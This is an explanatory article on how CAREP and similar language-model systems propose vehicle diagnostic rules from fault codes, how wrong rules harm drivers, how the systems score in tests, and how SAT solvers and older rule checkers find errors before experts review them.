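# Human oversight of vehicle diagnostic rules written by language models

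## What is a vehicle diagnostic rule, and how can a wrong one cause harm?

A vehicle diagnostic rule is a logical formula that picks out cars with a particular fault from the error codes their electronics have stored. Carmakers run these rules over data from whole fleets, for instance to find and count cars with a failing fuel level sensor. Experts have written the rules by hand, but in 2026 researchers at BMW and the University of Augsburg published CAREP, a system in which language models propose them. Anyone who has to approve a proposed rule needs to know what the formula does, where its inputs come from and what happens to a driver when it is wrong.

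### What a fault code records

A modern car has dozens of small computers called electronic control units, each of which manages a part of the vehicle, such as the engine, the brakes or the battery. When a unit detects a malfunction, it stores a diagnostic trouble code, or fault code. *Harnessing Event Sensory Data for Error Pattern Prediction in Vehicles* (Math, Lienhart and Schön, 2024) describes a large set of fleet data in which each code combines the number of the control unit, a base error code and a "fault byte" that takes one of two values. The data had 8,710 distinct codes from 61 control units.

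Some codes are standard across makers. In *Detecting DTC Requirement-Implementation Inconsistencies Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues give the example of U0121, which means that the car has lost communication with the anti-lock braking system (ABS) module. To reduce air pollution, the United States has required on-board diagnostics in new petrol cars since the 1996 model year. According to the California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet*, the system checks virtually every component that can affect emissions, lights a warning lamp when it finds a malfunction, and stores information for the technician. Makers add their own codes for the rest of the car.

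AUTOSAR's *Specification of Diagnostic Event Manager*, a common standard for carmakers and their suppliers, sets out the steps from an odd reading to a confirmed fault code. First, a monitor, which is a test routine for one component, reports a failure. The software then "debounces" the report, which means it waits, for example using a counter, until the failure has lasted long enough to count. The code is now pending, and it becomes confirmed once the failure has recurred often enough, for example in two driving cycles. The control unit can store a freeze frame with the code, which records values such as sensor readings and mileage, and can request a warning lamp. If the fault does not recur for a set number of cycles, the unit deletes the code. If the memory is full, a more significant entry replaces a less significant one.

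A workshop or server reads a filtered record, and the filter can contain mistakes. Zhang's group compared 89 fault-code routines from an automotive company with their written requirements, and domain experts confirmed a mismatch in 17. In a typical mismatch, the requirement would set a temperature limit of 90 degrees but the software would test for 95.

Even a correct code describes only a symptom. In *Learning Error Patterns from Diagnosis Trouble Codes*, Kriebel, Kusmenko and colleagues give the example of an electric car that measures too low a voltage while charging. The car stores the voltage and the matching code, but many different problems can cause that low reading. The code data is also very noisy. The sequences that Math and colleagues used held about 150 codes per car, over at most 30 days and 300 kilometres, and some codes only reflect a recurring electrical issue or follow a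 software update.

### From codes to error patterns

Engineers therefore look for combinations. An error pattern is a named vehicle fault that they recognise by a particular combination of fault codes, and the diagnostic rule is the formula that spells the combination out. Math, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning System for Error Pattern Rule Automation in Vehicles*, the first CAREP paper, give this example:

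dtc1 AND dtc2 AND (NOT dtc3 OR dtc4)

In words, the car has the error pattern if codes 1 and 2 are both present and either code 3 is absent or code 4 is present. A formula like this, in which every part is either true or false, is called Boolean, after the logician George Boole.

An invented fault makes it easier to follow. Suppose that on some model, water creeps into the connector of the ABS module and corrodes the contacts. The module drops out now and then, and while it is out the ordinary brakes work but the wheels can lock in an emergency stop. The four codes might then mean this:

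| Code | Invented meaning |
|---|---|
| dtc1 | No communication with the ABS module |
| dtc2 | Supply voltage at the ABS module too low |
| dtc3 | 12-volt battery weak |
| dtc4 | Wheel-speed signal implausible |

A lost-communication code together with a low-voltage code suggests a corroded connector. But a weak battery can produce the same two codes in a car whose connector is dry, so the rule excludes cars with a weak battery unless their wheel-speed signal is also implausible. The wheel-speed wires run through the same connector, so an implausible signal makes corrosion the more likely cause even when the battery is weak.

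AND makes a rule narrower. OR lets it cover a fault that shows itself in different ways, which is common. Kriebel and colleagues compare such a fault to flu, where the patient has a fever and may have nausea, limb pain, both or neither. NOT separates patterns that overlap. AND is usually applied before OR, so without its brackets the invented rule would flag any car with an implausible wheel-speed signal, whatever else the car had stored.

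NOT is probably the operator that needs the most care, because it treats a missing code as evidence. A code can be missing because the component is sound, but also because the monitor has not run yet, the code has aged out or another entry has displaced it from memory. A rule's result also depends on how "present together" is defined. Kriebel and colleagues group codes that lie close in time and distance, with one week and 50 kilometres as an illustration, and warn that the right limits depend on the fault. Some patterns unfold in seconds and others over much longer periods. The same formula can give a different answer for the same car if someone changes these limits.

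### Where rules run and who acts on them

Some diagnosis happens inside the car, where the monitors run and the control unit decides whether to store a code and request a lamp. But an error pattern often needs codes from several units, and under the AUTOSAR specification only software inside a control unit can directly access that unit's fault memory. The formula is therefore easier to evaluate where all the codes come together, in a workshop's diagnostic tool or on the maker's server. The codes get there by mobile connection or through a read-out at the workshop. Kriebel and colleagues also want vehicles to use learned patterns for self-diagnosis, so the division between diagnosis inside and outside the car isn't fixed.

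A maker can immediately change or withdraw a faulty rule on its server, but correcting a rule inside the car requires a software update that has to reach each vehicle.

Quality departments use error patterns to monitor the health of a fleet, and the number of matching cars can inform decisions about whether to recall a model and which cars to include. Workshops use the patterns to narrow down a repair. Drivers may hear from the maker directly. BMW offers a service that analyses vehicle data in real time and contacts the owner by app, e-mail, text message or in-car message, or by a phone call from an expert if the matter is urgent. According to BMW Group, its cars had already been sending service data to the customer's chosen service centre for many years, with permission, but the customer then had to contact the centre. A service like this needs a test for deciding from the data when to contact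 someone, and a Boolean rule over fault codes is an obvious candidate.

### Why experts write the rules, and what a language model adds

To write a rule, an expert studies the codes from cars that show an unexplained defect, along with the model, production details and code descriptions, and draws on past cases. The expert then writes a formula and revises it as new data come in. The work is slow, and Math and colleagues describe hundreds of error patterns across thousands of vehicle types. The most recent figures, from *seq2cause* (Math, 2026), are 29,100 types of code and 474 failure outcomes, with hundreds of codes from a single vehicle before it fails. Those 29,100 codes form about 423 million possible pairs, not counting combinations that include a third code or a NOT. Experts can't search them all, so they use experience to decide where to look, which is also why the knowledge tends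 to stay with a few people.

The CAREP papers call the experts' manual process error-prone but give no error rate for it. There is some evidence that it leaves gaps. Kriebel and colleagues ran a pattern-finding program on about a year of data from roughly 10,000 vehicles. The program found most of the patterns in the maker's own database that affected enough cars, as well as patterns that the database lacked and that experts judged important.

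A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by repeating that prediction. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can query a database and use the result to choose its next step before it answers. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. In CAREP, the collection holds descriptions of fault codes, known rules and dashboard messages. A rule-generating agent uses tools and retrieval to propose a rule, which remains a candidate until an authorised person approves it.

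Language models are attractive for writing diagnostic rules because they can go through code descriptions far faster than a person. But on their own, they favour what sounds plausible over what is logically necessary, according to *Neuro-symbolic rule discovery* (Math, Lorenz and Lienhart, 2026). For the wet ABS connector, a model might also require a code for low brake fluid because that code concerns the brakes too. The rule would read well but miss nearly every affected car.

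### How a wrong rule does harm

The CAREP papers compare candidate rules with expert-written rules, but do not track what happens to cars afterwards. The routes to harm below are therefore inferred from how the parts of the system fit together, and the numbers are invented. In this example, 300 cars in a fleet of 200,000 have water in the ABS connector, and the four-code rule above is assumed to find exactly those 300.

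**A missed fault** occurs when a vehicle has the fault but does not trigger the rule. Suppose the agent leaves out the exception for the wheel-speed signal, so that the rule ends at "NOT dtc3". Sixty of the 300 cars also have a weak battery, and the shortened rule misses all of them. The server sends no message, and no one books a workshop visit. The quality department counts 240 cars instead of 300, and if many more of the affected cars had old batteries, the count might be low enough for the department to put the case aside. Then one of the sixty drivers brakes hard on a wet road while the module has lost its connection, and the wheels lock. The car's ABS lamp may well have come on, since it does not depend on the server rule. But if the connection returns after a minute and the lamp goes out, the driver has little reason to act. Other faults can damage the vehicle itself. The California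 Air Resources Board warns that extended driving with an unrepaired fault can damage further components.

**A false alarm** is a vehicle that triggers the rule but does not have the fault. Suppose the agent drops the whole bracket and keeps only lost communication and low voltage. If 3,000 cars in the fleet have stored those two codes because of a weak battery, the rule flags 3,300 cars, and ten out of eleven have a sound connector. Their owners lose a day at the workshop. Some pay for a connector they did not need, and every needless repair on a brake system risks disturbing something that worked. For the most serious patterns, the response can go as far as immobilising the vehicle, as Math, Lienhart and Schön note, so a false alarm can take a sound car off the road. Later, when the maker calls about a real brake problem, an owner who has already made one pointless trip may put off the repair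 and keep driving a dangerous car.

**A wrong cause** can do harm even if the rule flags exactly the right cars. Suppose the formula correctly detects a pattern caused by a corroded connector, but the agent has labelled it "ABS module defective". The technician trusts the label and fits a new module. Unplugging and reseating the connector temporarily scrapes its contacts clean, so after the technician clears the fault memory, no code returns as the car leaves. An empty memory at that point proves very little, because the relevant test may not have run yet. The AUTOSAR specification has a separate status flag for whether a test has run since the last clearing, and the California Air Resources Board tells owners who fail an emissions inspection because of incomplete checks to drive normally for about a week. The customer leaves with a large bill and believes the brakes are repaired, but the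 connector is still corroding. The repair record now lists a replaced module and no further codes, which seems to confirm the wrong label.

Fault codes often don't identify the cause of a fault, so it is easy to get wrong. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) tested whether statistical classifiers could identify the faulty group of components in heavy-duty vehicle engines. For fuel-system faults, the text of the complaint alone led to the right group in 15 per cent of cases. Adding fault codes, such as P0087 for low pressure in the fuel rail, raised that to 38 per cent in a model trained to cope with missing inputs, which was still wrong more often than not. The percentages don't carry over to Boolean rules for cars, but the difficulty of identifying the cause probably does.

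A rule gives the same answer for the same combination of codes in every vehicle it covers, so its mistakes do not average out as they might among technicians, who may judge similar cars differently. The mistakes can also be concentrated in one part of the fleet. *Neuro-symbolic rule discovery* assumes a single true formula for each error pattern across all model ranges. If one model in the invented fleet has no monitor for a weak battery, code 3 can never appear there, so "NOT dtc3" is true for every car of that model. Each of those cars that loses contact with its ABS module because of an old battery then gets the message about a corroded connector.

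## How do agents generate rules from fault data, and how often are they right?

CAREP selects candidate fault codes statistically, using two small neural networks to estimate how much each code matters for an error pattern. A large language model then receives a short list of codes with some numbers attached, looks up their descriptions and writes five candidate rules. In a test on data from real vehicles, most of the codes in the first-ranked rules were correct, but on average the rules left out about half of the codes that the experts had used.

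### How CAREP builds a rule

The process starts with a group of cars that share an error pattern that has no rule yet. Math and colleagues treat each fault code as a word and each car's codes as a sentence, and train two transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on them. A code network, with about 90 million adjustable numbers, estimates which code a car will store next. A pattern network, with 15 million, estimates after each code how likely the car is to have each error pattern. These patterns include the one without a rule, so the training data must already show which cars have it.

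Both build on networks that Math and colleagues published in 2024. That version of the code network picked the right next code from 8,710 possibilities only about 23 per cent of the time. The pattern network did much better, with an F1 score of about 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses patterns or reports false ones.) For CAREP, the team required an F1 score of at least 0.9 before relying on the pattern network's estimates.

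The software then checks what each code in a car's history adds to the codes before it. Take the corroded ABS connector from the invented example. Suppose the pattern network puts its probability at 10 per cent, and at 80 per cent once the lost-communication code arrives. The information gain measures the size of that shift:

gain = D_KL( P(Y | x, z) ‖ P(Y | z) )

Y is the error pattern, x the new code and z the codes before it. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability estimates agree and grows as they move apart. The jump from 10 to 80 per cent gives about 2 bits, while a move from 10 to 11 per cent gives less than a thousandth of a bit. The average gain over many plausible histories, which the code network generates, is the conditional mutual information:

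I(Y; X | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the pattern. In theory, any value above zero makes the code a candidate. Real estimates are rarely exactly zero, so CAREP keeps a code only if its value lies a set number of standard deviations above the average.

The result is one list of candidate codes per car, and the lists are noisy. CAREP keeps the codes that turn up in a large enough share of them. It demands a larger share for rare patterns, where a few odd cars could otherwise decide the outcome. For a pattern that m cars show, the required share is

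τ(m) = 0.05 + 0.85 / (1 + e^(α(log m − log m₀)))

where m₀ is the median number of cars per pattern and α depends on how widely those numbers vary. A pattern with the median number of cars has a threshold of 47.5 per cent. If the numbers spread evenly around the median on a logarithmic scale, a pattern at the lower quartile needs about 69 per cent and a pattern at the upper quartile about 26 per cent. This protects against chance findings, but it works against OR. Suppose a rare fault shows itself through any one of three codes, each in a third of the affected cars. None of the three would pass a threshold of 69 per cent.

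Information gain has a size but no direction, and a rule needs both. For the direction, CAREP uses the Eells measure, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells:

C = average of [ P(Y | X, Z) − P(Y | Z) ]

In the example, C is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70. A negative value means that the code makes the pattern less likely, which suggests putting NOT before the code in the rule. In their second CAREP paper, Math and colleagues reverse the subtraction, writing P(Y | Z) − P(Y | X, Z), but still interpret a positive value as meaning that the code promotes the pattern. With that formula, the lost-communication code would score −0.70, and an engineer who programmed it as printed would put NOT before codes that indicate the fault. The paper's sample input has +0.70 for a code that raises the likelihood, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

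NOT also has a deeper problem because, according to the second paper, the software counts candidate codes only in cars that have the pattern. If a rule forbids a code outright, that code never occurs in those cars, and it is hard to see how the statistics could find it. The statistics are more likely to find a code like the weak-battery code in the ABS rule, because the rule makes an exception and some affected cars store the code. The papers do not discuss this problem or report how often CAREP recovered a NOT.

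To choose between AND and OR, CAREP checks whether two codes tend to appear in the same cars. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), calculated over the cars that have the pattern:

PMI(a, b | Y) = log [ P(a, b | Y) / ( P(a | Y) × P(b | Y) ) ]

If 100 cars have the pattern, and 50 of them store code a and 50 store code b, about 25 would store both by chance. If 45 store both, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 1.8, or about +0.6, which suggests that the rule should join the codes with AND. If only 5 do, the PMI is log 0.2, or about −1.6, which suggests that the codes are alternatives and the rule should join them with OR.

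PMI can't detect the simplest AND rule, though. If the true rule is "a AND b", every car with the pattern has both codes. The probabilities of a, of b, and of both together are then all 1, so the PMI is zero, the same as for two unrelated codes. The language model has to infer the rule from seeing both codes in nearly every car.

The language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the published test, then receives the candidate codes with their numbers, ten randomly chosen code sequences from affected cars, the cars' model range and any warning message on the dashboard. Amazon's Titan V2 model converts the stored descriptions into lists of numbers so that software can retrieve texts with similar meanings. The language model writes five rules, each with a written reason and a confidence of high, medium or low.

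In one published example of a fuel problem, every sample had the same dashboard message, and the three most frequent codes appeared in 54, 14 and 11 per cent of samples. The model used the codes' descriptions to link them to the fuel system. It also found a known rule for a fuel level sensor that does not reach its "empty" threshold. Because many of the codes had negative PMI values with each other, it proposed joining them with OR, which fitted the known rule. It gave another rule only medium confidence because the two codes in it were rare, even though they often occurred together. An expert can check each of these steps against the data, but a readable reason does not by itself make reviewers better at finding errors.

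### How the scores work

Math and colleagues score a candidate by comparing it with the expert's rule in two ways. The truth-table score lists every possible combination of the codes and checks whether the two formulas give the same answer. Their own illustration has an expert's rule "x1 AND x2" and a candidate "x1 OR x2":

| x1 present | x2 present | Expert: x1 AND x2 | Candidate: x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
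| no | no | false | false |
| no | yes | false | true |
| yes | no | false | true |
| yes | yes | true | true |

The formulas agree in two of four rows, so accuracy is 50 per cent. Recall is the share of the expert rule's true rows that are also true for the candidate, which is one out of one, or 100 per cent. Precision is the share of the candidate's true rows that are also true for the expert's rule, which is one out of three, or 33 per cent. If the expert's rule had used OR and the candidate had used AND, the values would swap, with a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 33 per cent.

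The truth-table score counts every row equally, but in a fleet some combinations are common and others never occur. Suppose 300 cars have both codes and are faulty, and another ten have only one code and are sound. A rule that uses OR instead of AND then causes ten false alarms. If 3,000 sound cars have only one code, the same mistake causes 3,000 false alarms and only 9 per cent of the flagged cars have the fault, but the truth-table score is the same as in the first fleet.

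An unnecessary AND has the opposite effect. For example, a language model might add the code for low brake fluid, dtc5, to the ABS rule, giving the candidate dtc1 AND dtc2 AND (NOT dtc3 OR dtc4) AND dtc5. In the 32-row truth table for five codes, the expert's rule is true in six rows and the candidate in three of those six, so they disagree in three rows. Accuracy is 91 per cent, precision 100 per cent and recall 50 per cent. But if only 6 of the 300 affected cars are also low on brake fluid, the candidate finds those 6 and misses the other 294, a sensitivity of 2 per cent.

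To compute the code-matching score, software removes the operators and compares the two lists of codes. Code precision is the share of the candidate's codes that are also in the expert's rule, and code recall is the share of the expert's codes that the candidate includes. The candidate with brake fluid has a code precision of 80 per cent and a code recall of 100 per cent. The score ignores logic, so "x1 AND x2" and "x1 AND NOT x2" count as a perfect match although no car can satisfy both.

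### What the test found

The test data contained 300,000 sequences of about 100 codes each, with 29,100 different codes in total, and 474 error patterns for which experts had written rules. Some of these rules involve more than 20 codes. The researchers divided 250,000 of the sequences into five equal folds. In each fold, they hid the rules for 20 randomly chosen patterns, each with at least 100 sequences, and had CAREP reconstruct them. They compared CAREP with four language models that received the code sequences and descriptions but not the statistics. The best of these was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that CAREP uses. The researchers also ran CAREP with its candidate codes but without the Eells measure and the PMI.

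| Score | Best plain model | CAREP without Eells measure and PMI | CAREP | CAREP, top five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table recall | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Truth-table precision | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Truth-table accuracy | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Code precision | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Code recall | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

All columns except the last are for the first-ranked rule. The last column appears to give the score of the best of the five rules, but a reviewer could benefit from that rule only by recognising it as the best.

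The list of candidate codes accounts for most of the improvement. It triples code precision from 0.25 to 0.75 even without the Eells measure and the PMI. This makes sense, because a language model that has to choose among 29,100 codes by their descriptions will find many that sound relevant. Adding the two measures raises truth-table recall from 0.53 to 0.70, but truth-table precision falls slightly and accuracy hardly changes. The rules became true in more of the situations where they should be, and probably also in more where they shouldn't. These scores support the claim that the measures help with one kind of error, but not the stronger conclusion of Math and colleagues that a language model cannot infer the right operators without them.

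A code recall of 0.47 means the average first-ranked rule lacks more than half of the expert's codes. Leaving codes out of an OR makes a rule miss faults, while leaving them out of an AND or after a NOT makes it raise false alarms.

The researchers also varied the two networks. With less training data and a smaller network, code precision in the candidate search was 39 per cent, against 50 per cent for the larger version with the same settings. Starting the search after 30 codes instead of 15 raised the pattern network's own F1 score from 90.6 to 92.6 per cent but, surprisingly, lowered code precision from 55 to 37 per cent. This is probably because the search skips the codes before its starting point, some of which belong in the rule. Math argues in *seq2cause* that a smaller error in predicting the next event also means a smaller error in identifying causes. This may well hold for a fixed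 set-up, but the 30-code result shows that a network can get better at recognising a pattern while the search gets worse at finding the pattern's codes.

### What the test leaves open

The biggest limitation is that the labels came from the hidden rules. A car is labeled with an error pattern exactly when the expert's formula is true for its codes. The pattern network learned from those labels and could reproduce them with an F1 score of about 0.9, so CAREP's task was to recover a formula from many examples of its output. A new defect has no formula to produce labels, so someone first has to identify the affected cars from repairs, complaints and warranty claims, and will get some wrong. The test also required at least 100 cars per pattern, which a new defect may not have when a rule is most needed. The language model could also look up all the rules that the researchers had not hidden, including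 closely related ones like the fuel sensor rule, but an entirely new kind of fault might have no related rule.

It is also hard to justify calling the codes "causes" of a physical defect. According to *seq2cause*, conditional mutual information indicates a cause only if causes come before their effects, there are no hidden common causes, and real dependencies are strong enough to cross the threshold. The underlying model also assumes that outcomes never influence the codes. This is true by definition in the test, where software computes the error pattern from the codes. It is not true of a physical defect such as water in the connector, which produces the codes and is therefore a hidden common cause of the kind the method assumes is absent.

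A rule written by CAREP could name a code as a cause when the code only helps to predict the fault. Suppose a faulty rain sensor stores a code whenever it rains, which is also when water gets into the ABS connector. The rain sensor code would then help to predict the connector fault and could become a candidate cause, although replacing the sensor would not fix the brakes. Only an intervention could distinguish a cause from such a predictor, for example if a technician dried and sealed the connector and checked which codes did not return. The CAREP studies include no interventions, so it is safer to read the "causes" in CAREP's output as useful signs.

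The papers also do not report how many candidate rules were logically equivalent to the expert's rule. An average recall of 0.70 could mean that seven out of ten rules were perfect and three useless, or that all ten were partly wrong. In the first case an expert could check the rules, approve most of them and discard the rest, while in the second every rule would need repair. The papers do not count how many cars each candidate would have missed or wrongly flagged either, though the researchers had the sequences to do so. No reviewer took part, so it is unknown how many of the errors an expert would have caught.

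The language models tested date from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the plain models' scores probably understate what a current model could do with the same descriptions and sequences. CAREP might also improve with a newer model, but the gap between it and a plain model could be quite different.

### Is the language model better than the tool below it?

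Other vehicle studies from 2026 had language models name a fault directly. A group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany uses hardware-in-the-loop test benches, where engineers connect a real or emulated control unit to a simulated car and inject faults. Software condenses continuous signals such as engine speed into a short text, and the language model picks one fault from a list. Picking from a list is easier than writing a Boolean rule over thousands of codes, but the results show how current language-model diagnostic set-ups perform.

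In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) retrained four small open models on six engine faults and tested them on 38 recordings. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 each got 31 right and Qwen2.5 got 29, but Mistral 7B got only 4, which is no better than guessing. It gave the same one or two labels regardless of the input. The other three models most often confused two accelerator pedal faults with similar signal summaries. Abboush and colleagues say the explanations stayed plausible even when the label was wrong, but they publish no ratings of the explanations, and they had the models return only a label in the accuracy test. They also announce a comparison with deep-learning classifiers but report no results for it.

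In *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026), the same group gave the model more help by supplying similar past cases and a list of fault locations that software had already ranked. The best models identified the location in 90 per cent of time windows for a petrol engine and 94 per cent for an electric car. When one of these models' answers were combined by a vote across all the windows of a recording, the result was correct for all 13 recordings. The paper does not report how often the first entry in the ranked list was already correct, so a program that always picked that entry might have done just as well. In the engine example it prints, engine speed deviated from normal more than four times as strongly as any other signal, and engine speed was the correct answer.

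A third study, *LLM Ensemble Fault Classification for Automotive HiL Validation* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026), combined the votes of several models. Three models together reached an average accuracy of 91.7 per cent, against 90.3 per cent for the best single model, and adding two more lowered the result slightly. The three-model ensemble was 100 per cent accurate in the two settings with only two or three possible faults, but 75 per cent accurate in the one with five. The labelled examples in the prompts came from earlier seconds of the test runs, which makes the task easier than diagnosing a new car. Again, there is no comparison with a method that doesn't use language models.

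*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven current language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant rather than on vehicle data. Each model diagnosed a run from a summary of the measurements, then diagnosed it again with one extra sentence giving the answer of a conventional statistical classifier. On average, the models were right in 64.7 per cent of cases on their own and 77.4 per cent with the classifier's answer. The classifier alone was right in 83.3 per cent, so adding the language models lowered its accuracy by 5.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 12.0).

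Most of the loss came from cases where the classifier's advice was correct but the models did not follow it. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and in 140 of them the final answer was still wrong. The reverse error was much rarer, with the model changing a correct answer to a wrong one in 15 of the 99 cases where only the model had been right. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the model or the classifier had it would have given 92.8 per cent accuracy, so each could have corrected some of the other's errors.

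Individual models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5, which on its own was as accurate as the classifier, ignored all 15 corrections it could have used. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 per cent of its corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically to either, they copied fewer errors but ignored even more corrections, and overall accuracy did not improve. In a smaller test with four models, more reasoning effort made the models better on their own but did not clearly close the gap.

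The result doesn't transfer directly to CAREP. Kim chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, and the prompt described the classifier's answer as a prior and not as physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. In tests on bearing faults, 3 of 22 comparisons showed a loss, 1 showed a gain and 18 were inconclusive. But CAREP also puts a language model on top of a statistical tool, so it has to be compared with the best part of the system on its own, which may not be the language model.

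The second CAREP paper provides figures for half of that comparison. Before the language model processes it, the statistical list of candidate codes has a code precision of 61 per cent and a code recall of 46 per cent. The paper compares these figures with 83 and 60 per cent for the complete system, but those match the scores for the top five rules. The first-ranked rule scores 78 and 47 per cent. So the language model is good at removing wrong codes, but its first choice recovers almost none of the missing ones.

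The other half concerns the logic, which a short program could build from the same numbers without a language model. It would put NOT before codes with a negative effect and join the others with AND or OR according to their frequencies and PMI. A decision tree, an older method that learns yes-or-no rules from labelled examples, could also use the same data. Neither CAREP paper tests either option. If a simple program did nearly as well, a maker could use the language model only to explain the rules and look up similar cases, where its mistakes would not change which cars a rule flags.

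## Which errors in a rule can a computer find before an expert looks?

A diagnostic rule is a formula, whether a language model or a simpler program proposes it, so a computer can check it in ways that it can't check a written diagnosis. It can find codes that don't exist, rules that no car could trigger, conditions that make no difference, and pairs of rules that flag the same car. It can't determine whether the formula describes the right fault. Most of the evidence on such checks comes from medicine, spaceflight, nuclear power and railways. One carmaker also used them, but on rules about which cars it could build rather than faults.

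### Codes that no car could store

The simplest check looks up each code from a candidate rule in the carmaker's catalogue. A language model may get a digit wrong, or name a code from a control unit that the cars covered by the rule don't have.

The lookup has to cover the vehicle model as well as the code. In the invented ABS example, dtc3 is a real code, but it can never appear on the model without a weak-battery monitor. A list of the monitors on each model would reveal this error before anyone examined a car.

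Such lookups seem to be worth running. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), Preece and Shinghal ran a checking program called COVER on five expert systems, which are programs that apply an expert's if-then rules. Of its checks, the lookups took the least computing time, and the problems they found were very often real errors.

### How a solver answers questions about a rule

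Other checks concern the rule's logic. A rule with 20 codes has a truth table of about a million rows, which a computer can go through. But each further yes-or-no item doubles the table, so it becomes far too large to go through once the question also involves the hundreds of options that determine which codes a car can store. A satisfiability (SAT) solver avoids the table. It takes a Boolean formula and either finds a combination of values that makes it true or proves that there is none.

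Engineers can put most questions about rules in that form. Here R is the candidate, R′ is the candidate with one condition removed, and S is another rule:

| Question | Formula for the solver | If the solver finds a car |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule ever be true? | R | It can, and this car is an example |
| Is the rule always true? | NOT R | It isn't, because this car escapes it |
| Does the condition matter? | (R AND NOT R′) OR (R′ AND NOT R) | It does, at least for this car |
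| Does S cover every car that R flags? | R AND NOT S | Only R flags this car |
| Can both rules flag the same car? | R AND S | Both flag this car |

Suppose the maker already has a rule for a weak 12-volt battery, dtc2 AND dtc3, which triggers a message about a new battery. The candidate is the ABS connector rule, dtc1 AND dtc2 AND (NOT dtc3 OR dtc4). To find out whether one car could match both, the solver receives the two formulas joined with AND:

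dtc1 AND dtc2 AND (NOT dtc3 OR dtc4) AND dtc2 AND dtc3

1. Codes 1, 2 and 3 each stand alone between ANDs, so the car must have all three.
2. Because code 3 is present, "NOT dtc3" is false, and the bracket can only be true if code 4 is present.
3. Nothing forbids code 4, so the solver returns a car that has stored all four codes.

The reviewer can now consider a specific car that has lost contact with its ABS module. The module's supply voltage is low, the battery is weak and the wheel-speed signal is implausible. The owner would get one message about a connector and another about a battery. That may be correct, since a car can have both faults, but the reviewer might want the message about the brakes to come first. The solver can find such a car but can't determine what to tell its owner.

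This example needed no guessing. When no condition fixes a code's value by itself, a solver assumes a value for one code, works out what follows, and tries the other value if it reaches a contradiction. If every attempt fails, no car can meet all the conditions. Davis, Logemann and Loveland published this method in 1962.

Engineers can add facts about the vehicles to the formula. For the model without a battery monitor, they add "AND NOT dtc3". The solver then finds that the battery rule can never be true on that model and that the bracketed part of the ABS rule has no effect there, so the ABS rule simplifies to dtc1 AND dtc2. But if an added assumption is false, the solver can rule out combinations that occur in real cars. For example, an engineer might state that a module that has lost contact can't also have an implausible wheel-speed signal on record. The solver would then report that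 no car matches both rules. That would be wrong, because a module with a corroded connector loses contact only now and then, and a car could easily record both codes over a week.

A condition that has no effect can be a sign of a serious mistake. Suppose the agent writes "dtc1 AND dtc2 AND (NOT dtc3 OR dtc1)", where the second dtc1 should be dtc4. A reviewer who reads quickly would think the bracket excludes cars with weak batteries. But the rule already requires dtc1, so the bracket excludes nothing, and the rule also flags the 3,000 cars whose only problem is a weak battery.

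A program can run one useful check without a solver by evaluating the rule for a car with an empty fault memory. If the agent writes "dtc1 AND dtc2 OR NOT dtc3", the formula isn't always true, because it is false for a car with only code 3. But it is true for every car with no stored codes, which is probably most of the fleet.

### What checkers have found in real rule collections

The first known program of this kind dates from 1982. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. The checker gathered all the rules that set the same value, such as the dose of one drug, and listed every combination of their conditions in a table. It then marked the rows where rules conflicted, repeated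 each other or were missing.

A published example for ONCOCIN's rule checker has seven rules for the dose of the drug Cytoxan, with three conditions that give eight combinations. In one combination, the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, but only one of the two matching rules reduced it. Another combination had two identical rules. Two more had no rule, and in both the blood counts again called for a lower dose. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker also suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

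Suwa and colleagues considered only conflicts to be definite errors. A duplicate may do no harm until someone changes one copy but not the other. The search for missing rules that Suwa and colleagues used would help little with fault codes, because most combinations of codes don't belong to any error pattern.

Later programs could follow chains in which one rule's conclusion feeds the next rule. CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, also looked for unnecessary conditions and for rules that depend on each other in a circle. By 1994, Preece and Shinghal had sorted the findings into four types of anomaly, which they regarded as symptoms of probable errors rather than errors in themselves. Redundancy means that a rule or condition changes nothing, ambivalence that rules lead to incompatible conclusions, circularity that rules depend on each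 other in a loop, and deficiency that no rule covers some possible input.

COVER checked five systems that their developers had already tested to their own satisfaction and delivered, and it still found mistakes. One system diagnosed faults in the unit that NASA's astronauts used to fly outside the spacecraft. One of its rules was meant to report that the automatic attitude hold had failed to correct a roll. But the rule required the attitude hold to be off and a gyro to be on, which could not both be true, so it could never apply. The first condition should have been that the attitude hold was on. In a diagnostic system, a mistake like this causes missed faults but no false alarms that might draw attention to it.

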